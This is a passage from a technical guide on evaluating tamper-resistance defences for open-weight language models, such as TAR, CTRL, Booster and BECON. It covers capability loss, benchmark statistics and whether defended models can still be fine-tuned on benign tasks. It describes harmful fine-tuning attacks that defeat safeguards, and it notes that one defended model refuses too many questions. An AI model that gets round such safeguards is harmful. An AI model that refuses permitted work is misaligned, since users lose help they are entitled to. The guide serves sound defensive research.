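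The CTRL and T-Vaccine models scored 7 to 9%, below the score expected from random guessing, so something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered their scores.

Part of the explanation was the few-shot examples, the solved questions included in the prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like. The CTRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept repeating an answer from one of the examples instead of answering the new question. The T-Vaccine version usually copied an example word for word, stopped before reaching an answer, or answered wrongly.

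Hossain and colleagues then removed the examples and ran the test again. The scores stayed at 8% for CTRL and 7% for T-Vaccine, so copying wasn't the only problem. The CTRL model produced wrong answers and degenerate text, such as the word "assistant" over and over, while the T-Vaccine model refused too many questions and got others wrong. An evaluator who finds a format problem therefore has to fix it and measure again before concluding that the underlying ability is intact.

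CTRL's own test would have missed all this. Hossain and colleagues checked their implementation on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The defended model scored about as well as before on the helpfulness rubric CTRL's developers use, but its MMLU-Pro score fell sharply.

However, the damage doesn't seem to come from CTRL's data rewriting. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same mixture of datasets without rewriting any of the data. That model copied the examples in the same way, and without examples it scored only 3%. CTRL therefore looks much worse than the undefended model but no worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. A developer who wants to use CTRL needs the first comparison, while a researcher who wants to know whether the data rewriting is harmful needs the second.

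### Keep the test conditions the same

The prompt template can change a score even when the questions stay the same. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply. An evaluator can put a question inside these markers or present it as plain text. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) tested both formats on the first released biosecurity version of TAR, using WMDP's biology questions.

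The model scored close to 25% when prompted with plain text and graded on the most probable of the four letters. With Llama-3's chat template, it mostly replied in free text that didn't necessarily start with a letter, so the letter probabilities at the start of the reply no longer measured its answer fairly. The score rose above 45% when GPT-4o or human readers extracted the answer from the full reply. The forget material in TAR's first retain set caused this weakness, and the second released version, trained on cleaned data, didn't show it.

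In this case the usual procedure made the suppression look more complete than it was. The same mistake could make a harmless ability look lost when it isn't. Qi and colleagues recommend trying a few reasonable variations of the prompt, since nobody can try them all. To estimate how much capability the defense removed, an evaluator needs to try the same variations on the undefended model. Otherwise the evaluator may compare the defended model's score on its best prompt with the undefended model's score on the default prompt.

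Published baselines are risky for the same reason. Tamirisa and colleagues give the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct an MT-Bench score of 8.1, Qi and colleagues give it 6.8, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, give it 7.8. These scores span 1.3 points, compared with the 1.8-point loss that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for TAR. When Qi and colleagues tested the second biosecurity version of TAR, it scored 5.3, a loss of 1.5 points from their baseline. Measured against the 8.1 from Tamirisa and colleagues, the loss would be 2.8 points.

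### A letter score can hide damage to written answers

Qi and colleagues ran both released biosecurity versions of TAR on a wider set of tests than the original paper used. They largely confirmed the published loss on MMLU, but found much larger losses on tests where the model has to write out a solution.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
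| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of ten) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The second version kept 74% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU, but about 6% on GSM8K, where guessing is almost useless. Anyone who relied on MMLU would have seen a loss in this model but badly underestimated the damage to mathematics.

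Qi and colleagues attribute the losses to nonsensical output on many of the questions. A model with this problem could easily keep most of its MMLU score, because MMLU doesn't require it to write anything. Small errors also accumulate in longer answers. Suppose a damaged model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token. It will choose a single letter almost as well as before, but only 22% of its 150-token solutions will stay on track.

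However, the same models did tolerably well on MT-Bench, which also requires long answers, and that doesn't fit a general inability to write. One possible explanation is that TAR's retain data included a large set of chat-style instructions, which protected the model's fluency in conversation but not in other formats. Running GSM8K with and without the chat template would test this. If the score recovers in the chat format, the loss is narrower than it looks in the table, though still serious for anyone who uses the model in other formats.

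The table also shows why an evaluator should record the exact version of the model. The two TAR versions look equally capable on MMLU, where they differ by less than a point, but the second is ahead by 17 points on HumanEval and by more than 21 on BBH. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same method and settings for the retrained models and changed only the data.

Che and colleagues got a more extreme result when they applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves. For each of eight unlearning methods, they saved eight checkpoints and reported the one that best combined suppression with general ability. Their TAR model scored 54% on MMLU, down from 64%, so it kept 74% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, the same share as the second released version. But its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2, where 1 is the lowest score they count. They note that the model often struggled with basic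 fluency.

The same thing happened with gradient difference, an unlearning method that isn't designed to resist fine-tuning. It scored 52% on MMLU and 1.3 on MT-Bench, while RMU scored 59% and 6.8. The RMU model could hold a conversation and the gradient difference model could hardly write, though their MMLU scores were 7 points apart. Tamper resistance therefore isn't the only possible cause of such a collapse.

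The released models, by contrast, scored above 5 on MT-Bench, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the details of training. Any measurement of the capability lost to TAR applies only to the model tested. A developer who trains a new one has to measure the loss again, using at least one test that requires written answers.

It is unclear why the TAR model did so much worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The harder questions or the written reasoning could be responsible. An evaluator could tell which by rescoring both the TAR model and the undefended model on MMLU-Pro from the letter probabilities, without written reasoning. If the TAR model then kept about 70% of its above-chance accuracy, as on MMLU, the main problem would be writing out the reasoning. If it still kept only 20 to 40%, the model would have lost knowledge or reasoning ability that MMLU largely missed.

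## Work out how large a loss an average score can hide

An average score can hide a serious loss even when it is measured fairly. Averaging spreads a loss on a few questions over all of them, and the score also varies by chance because a test has a limited number of questions. An evaluator can calculate both effects in advance to find how large a loss the benchmark would miss.

### A loss on few questions barely moves the average

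If accuracy falls by d points on a share s of the questions and stays the same on the rest, then

fall in the average = s × d.

If a defence lowers accuracy by 30 points on 2% of the questions and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. On MMLU, 2% is about 280 questions, slightly more than an average subject contains. A reader who sees only the 0.6-point drop can't tell this model from one that lost 0.6 points across all questions, or 6 points on a tenth of them.

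Gains on some questions can completely hide a loss on others. If a model loses 9 points on 10% of the questions and gains 1 point on the other 90%, its average score stays the same. A defence that ends with a round of ordinary instruction training, as the refusal version of TAR does, could plausibly produce this pattern.

MT-Bench also averages scores across eight categories, each marked out of ten. If the coding score fell by 3 points and the others stayed the same, the overall score would fall by less than 0.4.

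Losses this uneven occur at least when developers modify models for speed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had a language model rate answers on a seven-point scale. One shortcut, skipping some of the model's layers, lowered ratings by 0.7 points on English prose and 2.5 points on multi-step mathematics. With that shortcut, the model solved 6 of 27 mathematics problems, down from 19.

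### How far a score moves by chance

A model with accuracy p on N questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is the typical distance between its score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. When an evaluator compares two scores as if they came from independent runs, the variances add, and the 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/N).

The 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent scores is 1.1 points for models near 65% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions, and 5.8 points for models near 45% on the 560 MMLU-Pro questions that Hossain and colleagues use. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

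The dilution rule and these margins together show how large a loss the average could hide. A group of MMLU questions that falls from 65% accuracy to guessing loses 40 points, so it would have to make up 2.8% of the test, or about 390 questions, to lower the average by 1.1 points. On the MMLU-Pro sample, a fall from 45% to guessing is 34 points, and the group could make up 17% of the test, which is more than two of the 14 fields if they are of average size.

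Scoring the suspect questions separately can reveal the loss. In the example of 280 questions that lose 30 points, the MMLU average falls by 0.6 points, which is about one standard error and could easily be noise. On the 280 questions alone, accuracy falls from 65% to 35%, which is more than seven standard errors. The evaluator has to choose the group before looking at the results, because about three of MMLU's 57 subjects would appear damaged at the usual 5% threshold even if the defence had harmed none of them.

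### Count the questions that flip

The margins above are wider than necessary because the defended and undefended models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference question by question, which cancels out the difficulty of questions that are hard for both models.

When answers are scored right or wrong, the fall in accuracy over N questions is (b − c)/N, where b is the number of questions that only the undefended model gets right and c is the number that only the defended model gets right. If the two models are equally good, the standard error of this difference is √(b + c)/N, so questions on which they agree add nothing to the uncertainty. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that at 50% accuracy, with 10% of answers flipping between right and wrong, ignoring the fact that both models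 answered the same questions makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

They use a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947). If the defence did no harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of at least b losses in b + c flips.

Some answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same command, and 1.3% of the scored answers flipped. Changing the software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. These flips happen because computers add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change everything after it. Compression causes more flips, with two compressed versions of the model flipping 15% and 21% of the answers on MMLU-Pro.

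The table shows how churn affects the MMLU example. The defence turns 84 right answers wrong, which is 30% of 280. The background flips are in addition to these 84 and occur equally often in both directions.

| Background flips | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 224 | 140 | 0.14 points | below 0.00001 |
| 8% | 647 | 563 | 0.25 points | 0.009 |
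| 20% | 1,492 | 1,408 | 0.38 points | 0.06 |

Accuracy falls by 0.6 points in every row. Without pairing, the standard error would be 0.57 points and the probability of a fall at least this large by chance would be about 0.15, so the test could not distinguish the loss from noise. With pairing, the test detects the loss clearly at 2% churn but not at 20%. The smallest loss the test can detect therefore depends on how much churn tamper-resistant training causes, which an evaluator has to measure for each model.

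Churn also limits how small a loss the MMLU-Pro sample can detect. If 20% of answers flip, the paired 95% margin of error on 560 questions is 3.7 points, and the one-sided test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 4.7 points. With all 12,032 questions, it would have the same chance of detecting a loss of 1 point.

Asking each question several times and averaging reduces the churn caused by randomness in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that this randomness usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions, and that averaging it out can reveal differences several times smaller. But repeated answers to one question aren't independent evidence, and neither are answers to different wordings of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions rather than individual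 wordings to estimate the error. Evaluations that use several prompt templates need the same kind of resampling.

Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening the test by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the model ten times with a little randomness and found 5,604 MMLU-Pro questions on which its score never changed. The remaining questions captured 86 to 89% of the flips that compression caused. This is risky when looking for hidden losses, because the dropped questions include ones the model always gets right, and a defence that removes a topic could make the model fail on those.

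They propose a max-drop test for losses confined to one task. It takes the task with the most lopsided flips and uses simulated coin tosses to check how lopsided the worst task would look by chance. This accounts for the false alarms that come from searching many tasks. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only 0.11 points over six benchmarks combined (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. They tested ten variants of this model, so one such result may be luck, but an evaluator should still follow it up with new questions on the same task.

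Their most quoted result, that the method can detect a loss of 0.3 points, should also be treated with caution. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter model, with a pooled p-value of 0.025. They flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which could produce a false alarm rate of up to 15%. The evidence is much stronger for the 0.6-point loss they found in another version of that model, where the p-value is about 0.00001.

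### Changes that leave the score where it was

A large number of flips is informative even when gains and losses balance. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed chat models with six methods and compared them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 2% at most, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. That count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by a further 43% on MMLU.

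Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the average gap for Llama-2-70B was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Many of the changed wrong answers became correct.

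Dutta and colleagues argue that balanced flips matter because the compressed 70-billion-parameter models also did worse in conversation. Their MT-Bench scores fell from 7.4 to between 6.8 and 7.2, and a manual reading found more mistakes and ignored instructions. However, some smaller models scored higher after compression, probably because of noise in GPT-4's marks, and the manual reading was subjective.

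Kübler and colleagues object that a flip rate doesn't separate harmless changes in answers from damage. They tested two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first lost no accuracy, while the second lost 0.8 points, far too consistently to be chance. They are right about the change in benchmark accuracy, which depends only on the difference between b and c. But a high flip rate at equal accuracy shows that the defended model behaves differently, which is a good reason to test abilities outside the benchmark.

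A model can also change without any flips. In the earlier question on cell division, the probability of the right option fell from 90% to 40% and the other three rose to 20% each, but the model still answered correctly. Total variation measures this change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, which is 0.5 here. A more common measure is KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the old probability of each option and q is the new one. Here it is 0.55. Both measures are zero for an unchanged model.

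The same calculation works for every next token in a text, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was less reliable across different models and texts, where it was lower for the copy with more changed top tokens in 11% of comparisons, against 1% for total variation. Within one model and one text, both measures ranked the copies almost perfectly by how many top tokens had changed.

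Neither measure shows whether a change did any harm. Felicio describes two pruned copies of a small Gemma model that had the same KL divergence on school mathematics problems and nearly the same number of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and warns that the ratio near one may not hold for them, so it may not hold for defended models either.

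Divergence is most useful for deciding which abilities to test. An evaluator can compute the total variation between the defended and undefended models on ordinary text from many subjects, languages and formats, then test ability directly where it is highest. Some divergence is intended on text close to the forget set.

### Decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable

Papers often treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as proof that a method doesn't reduce capability. Suppose a developer measures a 2-point fall on 560 questions, with 20% of answers changing between right and wrong. The paired 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 5.7. The fall isn't significant, but the true loss could still be large enough for the model to have dropped to guessing on a sixth of the questions. With fewer questions, the developer would be even less likely to find a significant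 loss.

An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim that there is no meaningful loss. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin in both directions. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A small sample no longer helps the developer, because the test fails if the interval is too wide.

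Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale before the experiment. With 220 prompts, the interval for the whole set was about ±0.11 points. A 4-bit version of the model passed and a 3-bit version failed. As a check on the judge and the analysis, Kaplan also sampled the unmodified model twice for every prompt. The expected difference between those two sets of answers is zero, and the measured difference was −0.05 points, with an interval that included zero. Kaplan also included two modifications already known to do damage, to confirm that the test could detect a real loss.

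Kaplan tested methods for speeding up models, not defences, but argues that the design suits any change meant to preserve quality, including safety filtering. For tamper-resistant training, the evaluator would have to leave out the suppressed subject, because the loss there is deliberate.

A developer has to set the margin before seeing the result, because afterwards they can always choose one that fits. If Tamirisa and colleagues had stated beforehand that they would accept a loss of up to 2 points on MT-Bench from TAR, readers could have judged that limit separately from the 1.8-point fall.

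A model can pass an equivalence test on its average score despite a large loss on a small subset of questions. In the MMLU example with 8% churn, the 90% interval for the average loss runs from 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the loss is statistically significant but well within a margin of 2 points. A model whose accuracy fell by 30 points on 280 questions would therefore pass.

Each group that matters needs its own margin and enough questions to test it. If 10% of answers flip, a subject with 100 questions has a 90% interval of ±5.2 points, so it can't pass a 5-point margin even if the measured loss is zero. An evaluator who wants to rule out only losses, not gains, needs about 250 questions to give an undamaged subject an 80% chance of passing. Many of MMLU's subjects are too small for this, so the evaluator would have to find or write more questions.

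### Whether MMLU-Pro can stand in for other tests

Testing would take much less work if one benchmark reliably fell whenever any important ability did. Hossain and colleagues rely on MMLU-Pro, and the evidence in their appendix comes from eight attacks on each of six models. MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10% in 28 of the 48 attacked models. Four other tests each fell that much in 79 to 89% of those 28 cases, or 22 to 25 models.

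Hossain and colleagues don't report how often another ability fell in the other 20 cases, where MMLU-Pro held up. Suppose instruction following fell in 25 of the 28 cases. It might also have fallen in 2 of the other 20, which would make MMLU-Pro a fairly safe guide, or in 12, which would mean MMLU-Pro misses many losses. The published 89% would be the same either way. Anyone with the scores for all 48 models could count how many of the 20 had such a loss.

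The reported correlations are weak enough to allow such cases. Across the 48 models, changes in MMLU-Pro scores had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.69 with changes in five other capability tests, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the losses identically. Even at 0.69, the two rankings share less than half of their variation. Changes in LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, were uncorrelated with changes in MMLU-Pro. Biology skills may change independently, or LAB-Bench may be too hard for models of this size to show a loss. Either way, an evaluator can't use MMLU-Pro to check for damage to biology skills.

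Sampling error also makes the 10% threshold less reliable. If the threshold is relative, as it is elsewhere in the paper, it equals 4.5 points for a model that starts at 45%. On 560 questions, the margin of error for a paired comparison is 3.7 points if 20% of the answers switch between right and wrong, so a model with a moderate loss could fall above or below the threshold by chance.

All 48 models had been attacked, so the published figures don't show the effect of adding a defence. That effect could be different, because a defence's retain set may protect the kind of knowledge MMLU-Pro tests and leave other abilities exposed, whereas there is no particular reason to expect an attacker's fine-tuning to spare that knowledge. TAR's second released version showed a similar pattern, keeping most of its above-chance accuracy on the older MMLU while failing at school mathematics. A steady MMLU-Pro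 score therefore doesn't justify skipping the other tests.

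## Test whether the model still learns benign tasks

Every test so far scores the answers of a model whose weights stay fixed. But people who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, and two models that give identical answers can learn at very different speeds. So no test of the released model's answers can show whether a defence has made it harder to fine-tune. To find out, an evaluator has to fine-tune the model on benign tasks and measure how quickly it learns.

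### Same answers, different learning speeds

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It computes

output = w₁x₁ + s · w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights that fine-tuning can change, and s is a fixed multiplier that it can't. Suppose s is 1 and w₂ is 2. If a developer changes s to 0.1 and w₂ to 20, the product s · w₂ is still 2, so the output stays the same for every possible input. A benchmark, a calibration test and a comparison of output probabilities would all find no difference.

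Now a user trains both versions on a task for which the right value of s · w₂ is 3. The loss is half the mean squared error, and the two inputs are uncorrelated, each with a mean square of 1. Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss, by the slope times a step size. If e is the error in s · w₂, the slope for w₂ is s · e. At step size 1, w₂ therefore moves by −s · e, the product s · w₂ moves by −s² · e, and the error after one step is

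(1 − s²) · e.

The multiplier s shrinks both the slope and the effect that each change in w₂ has on the product. With s = 1, one step moves w₂ from 2 to 3 and finishes the task. With s = 0.1, one step moves w₂ from 20 to 20.1, which raises the product from 2 to 2.01 and leaves 99% of the error. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes about 459 steps, since 0.99 to the power of 459 is just under 0.01.

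A larger step size barely helps, because w₁ has no small multiplier and its training diverges at any step size above 2. The best single step size, about 1.98, still needs 231 steps. If both inputs instead pass through a multiplier of 0.1, a step size of 100 finishes the task in one step. An evaluator who tried only step size 1 in that case would wrongly conclude that the model could hardly learn.

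The effect also occurs outside toy models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) slowed learning in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters without changing its outputs.

### Slowing the harmful task on purpose

Some defences try to produce this kind of slowness only for harmful tasks. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea using the condition number of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction a user could move the weights. Its condition number, κ, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, or roughly the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. In the two-weight model with s = 0.1, the curvature is 1 for w₁ and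 s² = 0.01 for w₂, so κ is 100.

The attacker they consider freezes the part of the model that turns inputs into features and trains only a linear layer on top. In the two-weight model, the multipliers are the frozen part. A model counts as immunized if it meets three conditions:

- On the harmful task, κ is much larger with the model's features than with the raw inputs.
- On the pre-training task, κ is no larger with the model's features than with the raw inputs.
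- The model still performs competitively on the pre-training task.

The link to speed is a standard result for gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with no flat directions. With a suitable constant step size, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. This bound falls by 10% per step at κ = 10, by 1% at κ = 100, and by 0.01% at κ = 10,000.

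Learning can also slow down on benign tasks, because every task uses the same frozen features. Zheng and colleagues show that a task's curvature depends on both the features and the directions in which that task's data vary. If the harmful and benign data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no choice of features can maximise κ for the harmful task and minimise it for the benign one.

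The two-weight model illustrates both outcomes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary equally in the harmful data, so that s = 0.1 raises κ from 1 to 100. In one benign dataset, x₂ varies ten times as much as x₁. The curvature in the second direction becomes s² × 100 = 1, so the change lowers κ from 100 to 1 and the model learns the task in one step. In a second benign dataset, x₁ and x₂ vary as they do in the harmful data, so κ is 100 and an error in the second direction takes 459 steps to correct.

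If the first dataset was the pre-training data, this model satisfies the formal definition. The definition covers only one benign task, so it doesn't test how well the model learns the second dataset. A developer can therefore prove that a model is immunized and still release one that learns slowly on harmless tasks the proof didn't cover.

A partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose 90% of a benign task's starting loss comes from the error in w₁ and 10% from the error in w₂. The first step removes all of the loss in the undefended version and about 90% of it in the version with s = 0.1, which doesn't reach 1% of its starting loss until step 115. An evaluator who stopped training once the loss had fallen by 90% would see no delay.

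The proofs cover linear models. Zheng and colleagues also report success with deep image classifiers, though they acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover them. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to a language model, Llama-2-7B, and fine-tuned the result on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples. It then gave harmful answers to 27.8% of malicious prompts, compared with 23.9% for a model with plain safety training, and the two learned the mathematics about equally well. The theory gives a reason to test whether the method impairs learning of benign tasks, but this version neither impaired it nor protected the model better than plain safety training did.

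### BECON, and why a slow bound doesn't prove slow learning

Nguyen and colleagues also object to the argument itself, because the formula with κ gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and learning can be much faster than that limit. In the two-weight model with s = 0.1, for example, κ is 100 and the limit allows 99% of the squared distance to remain after one step. But a task that only requires changing w₁ is finished after that step.

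Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the remaining loss, which is needed to prove that learning is slow. The bound rises with the condition number κ and falls with the size of the gradients the attacker encounters during training, so a large κ guarantees little if those gradients are also large. The derivation assumes a strongly convex loss and gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Language models don't have convex losses, and people fine-tune them on small batches, so the result can motivate a defence's design but doesn't guarantee how any real model will behave.

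Their defence, BECON, therefore targets both quantities. One term shrinks the harmful gradient, much as Booster does, and two others stretch the curvature. Computing a language model's Hessian is infeasible, so for these two terms BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into groups of four, computes the length of each group's gradient, and pushes the shortest down and the longest up. The remaining term is the ordinary loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers. No term covers performance on benign tasks or the ability to learn them.

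Nguyen and colleagues then measured both on Llama-2-7B. ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and in AGNEWS it sorts news articles into four topics.

| Test | Undefended | BECON | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, as released | 45.66 | 45.14 | −0.52 |
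| ARC, as released | 76.30 | 71.74 | −4.56 |
| HellaSwag, as released | 58.96 | 55.26 | −3.70 |
| TruthfulQA, as released | 38.94 | 42.54 | +3.60 |
| SST2, after fine-tuning on it | 93.90 | 93.50 | −0.40 |
| AGNEWS, after fine-tuning on it | 84.10 | 88.47 | +4.37 |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on it | 18.17 | 15.97 | −2.20 |

BECON lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by half a point. The model kept 97% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU, 91% on ARC and 89% on HellaSwag, with chance set at 25% because each question has four options. The larger losses did appear on standard benchmarks, but not on MMLU, the one that papers usually report.

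After fine-tuning, the defended model was better than the undefended one at classifying news but worse at school mathematics. Its GSM8K accuracy was 15.97%, about 2 points (12% in relative terms) below the undefended model's, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Even on the full test set of 1,319 problems, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent scores near 17% is about 2.9 points. According to the appendix, these experiments used a single random seed, although the same 15.97% also appears in another comparison as an average over three.

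Comparing BECON's effects on harmful and benign training gives a rough idea of how selectively it slows learning. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the BECON model on harmful data alone, 1% of its answers were harmful after 5 epochs (passes through the data), 27% after 20 and 53% after 100, so BECON delays harmful learning but doesn't stop it. The benign tests used the same learning rate and ran for 20 epochs, the point at which the harmful rate was about half its 100-epoch level. By then the BECON model had matched or passed the undefended one on SST2 and AGNEWS, so BECON probably slowed those tasks less than the harmful one. The comparison is loose because a harmfulness rate and a classification accuracy measure progress on different scales.

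They also added BECON's terms to an unlearning method and suppressed hazardous biology in another model, Zephyr-7B. After three epochs of training to restore the knowledge, its error rate on the hazardous questions was still 74%, close to the 75% expected from guessing. With the unlearning method alone, the error rate fell from 74% to 49%. They didn't test how fast the protected model learns harmless biology. This is the most important gap in these results because, if the argument about shared directions is right, the delay should be largest there.

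### Booster's better scores, and the choice of baseline

Booster penalises a model for learning quickly from harmful data, which could make all learning harder, but Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They gave several models safety training, either plain or with one of the defences, and then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, a fifth harmful and the rest from GSM8K. The scores are the percentage of mathematics problems each model solved afterwards.

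| Model | Plain safety training | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.9 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.7 | 54.4 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | not tested | 70.8 | 69.6 |

Booster beat plain safety training by 2.2 to 5.4 points on all four models. Llama-2-7B also improved on clean data, scoring 16.5 with Booster and 12.2 without it, so the harmful examples don't explain the gain.

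However, plain safety training scored well below the undefended Llama-2-7B, which reached 18.2 after fine-tuning on GSM8K. That figure comes from a different table, but BECON's score on clean data is identical in both, so the conditions were probably the same. Booster scored 16.5, BECON 16.0 and plain safety training 12.2. It seems that safety training made the model worse at learning the task, and that Booster and BECON avoided part of that loss.

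A developer who has to add safety training anyway gains about 4 points by choosing Booster, but the safeguard as a whole still causes a net loss of 1.6 points. A paper that reports only the first comparison can make a defence seem to improve the model.

It isn't clear why Booster and BECON help. When Nguyen and colleagues added only the gradient penalty to plain safety training, Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score rose from 10.9 to 15.1, and when they added only the curvature terms, it rose to 15.0. Such similar gains from different penalties suggest a common cause. Perhaps either penalty keeps the model from fitting its safety data so closely that it loses other abilities, but nobody seems to have tested this.

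The comparison also barely measures how fast the models learn. Most runs lasted about 1,250 steps, and every model used the same learning rate. A model that had learned all it could after 100 steps would get the same score as one that needed 1,000. The results are good evidence against the claim that Booster leaves a model unable to learn mathematics. They don't test the narrower prediction that Booster delays learning on tasks whose gradients resemble those of harmful data, and school mathematics probably isn't such a task.

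### What developers have tested so far

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early paper from the group behind RepNoise, provides a standard for these tests. Its trainability condition requires the defended model to reach about the same performance as the undefended one on any harmless dataset, within a similar number of training steps. A model fails if it needs ten times as many steps or stops improving before it reaches that performance.

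The paper treats trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But it warns that such a model would give ordinary users an innocent reason to remove the defence. This seems right, and it means that poor trainability could eventually weaken the protection too, because once people with harmless projects have worked out how to remove the defence and shared the method, attackers can use it.

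*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also contains the clearest example of a model that looked intact but had stopped learning. The defence trained Llama-2-7B-chat to lower its loss on refusals and raise its loss on harmful answers. After a 75-step attack, a GPT-4 judge rated the answers 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the same as before any tampering. The loss on 100 samples of ordinary web text had also stayed about the same, so that measure showed no damage to the model's capabilities. But the defended model failed to learn a benign task, turning sentences about video games into a structured list of facts, from 300 training examples.

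The experiment is small, and the paper presents it as a demonstration rather than a robust result. The defence held at a learning rate of 0.00008, but at 0.0001 the model learned the harmful behaviour. The benign task might also have become learnable at the higher rate, in which case the user would have had to choose between a trainable model and a protected one. Still, the example shows that a steady loss on ordinary text can't replace a fine-tuning test.

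The video-game task reflects the same paper's advice to choose tasks that the model does badly on before training. An untrained model rarely produces the right structured format, so it has plenty of room to improve. The five tasks that RepNoise's developers used were also of this type, so their good results are better evidence than good results on a film-review task would be, though only for a narrow range of uses.

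TAR's developers tested whether two of their models could still learn one benign subject, economics. They fine-tuned the models on economics text for two epochs and measured accuracy on MMLU's two high-school economics subjects.

| TAR model | Economics before | Economics after | Hazardous questions before | Hazardous questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
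| Chemical security | 58.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Both models improved by 4 to 5 points, and their scores on hazardous knowledge stayed close to guessing. This rules out the worst case, in which any further training does nothing or ruins the model. The gains are modest for a test with about 600 questions, but seeing them in both models is reassuring.

The developers report no undefended control, so we don't know how much TAR impaired learning. If the same training would have raised the undefended model from 70 to 75, TAR lowered the starting point but left the gain intact. If it would have raised the model from 70 to 80, TAR halved the gain. The undefended model might also have stayed at 70 because it already knew what the text contained, in which case the TAR models were recovering economics knowledge that the defence had damaged rather than learning something new. The published numbers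 fit all three cases equally well. Economics is also far from biology and chemistry, so a delay due to shared directions would be least visible there.

### Choose the models and the tasks

A proper test needs an undefended model, a defended model, and a third model trained on the same safety data as the defended one but without the tamper-resistance terms. The difference between the undefended and defended models is the total loss in the ability to learn benign tasks. The difference between the third model and the defended one is the part of that loss due to tamper resistance. In the Booster comparison, this part was negative, meaning the defended model did better than the third model.

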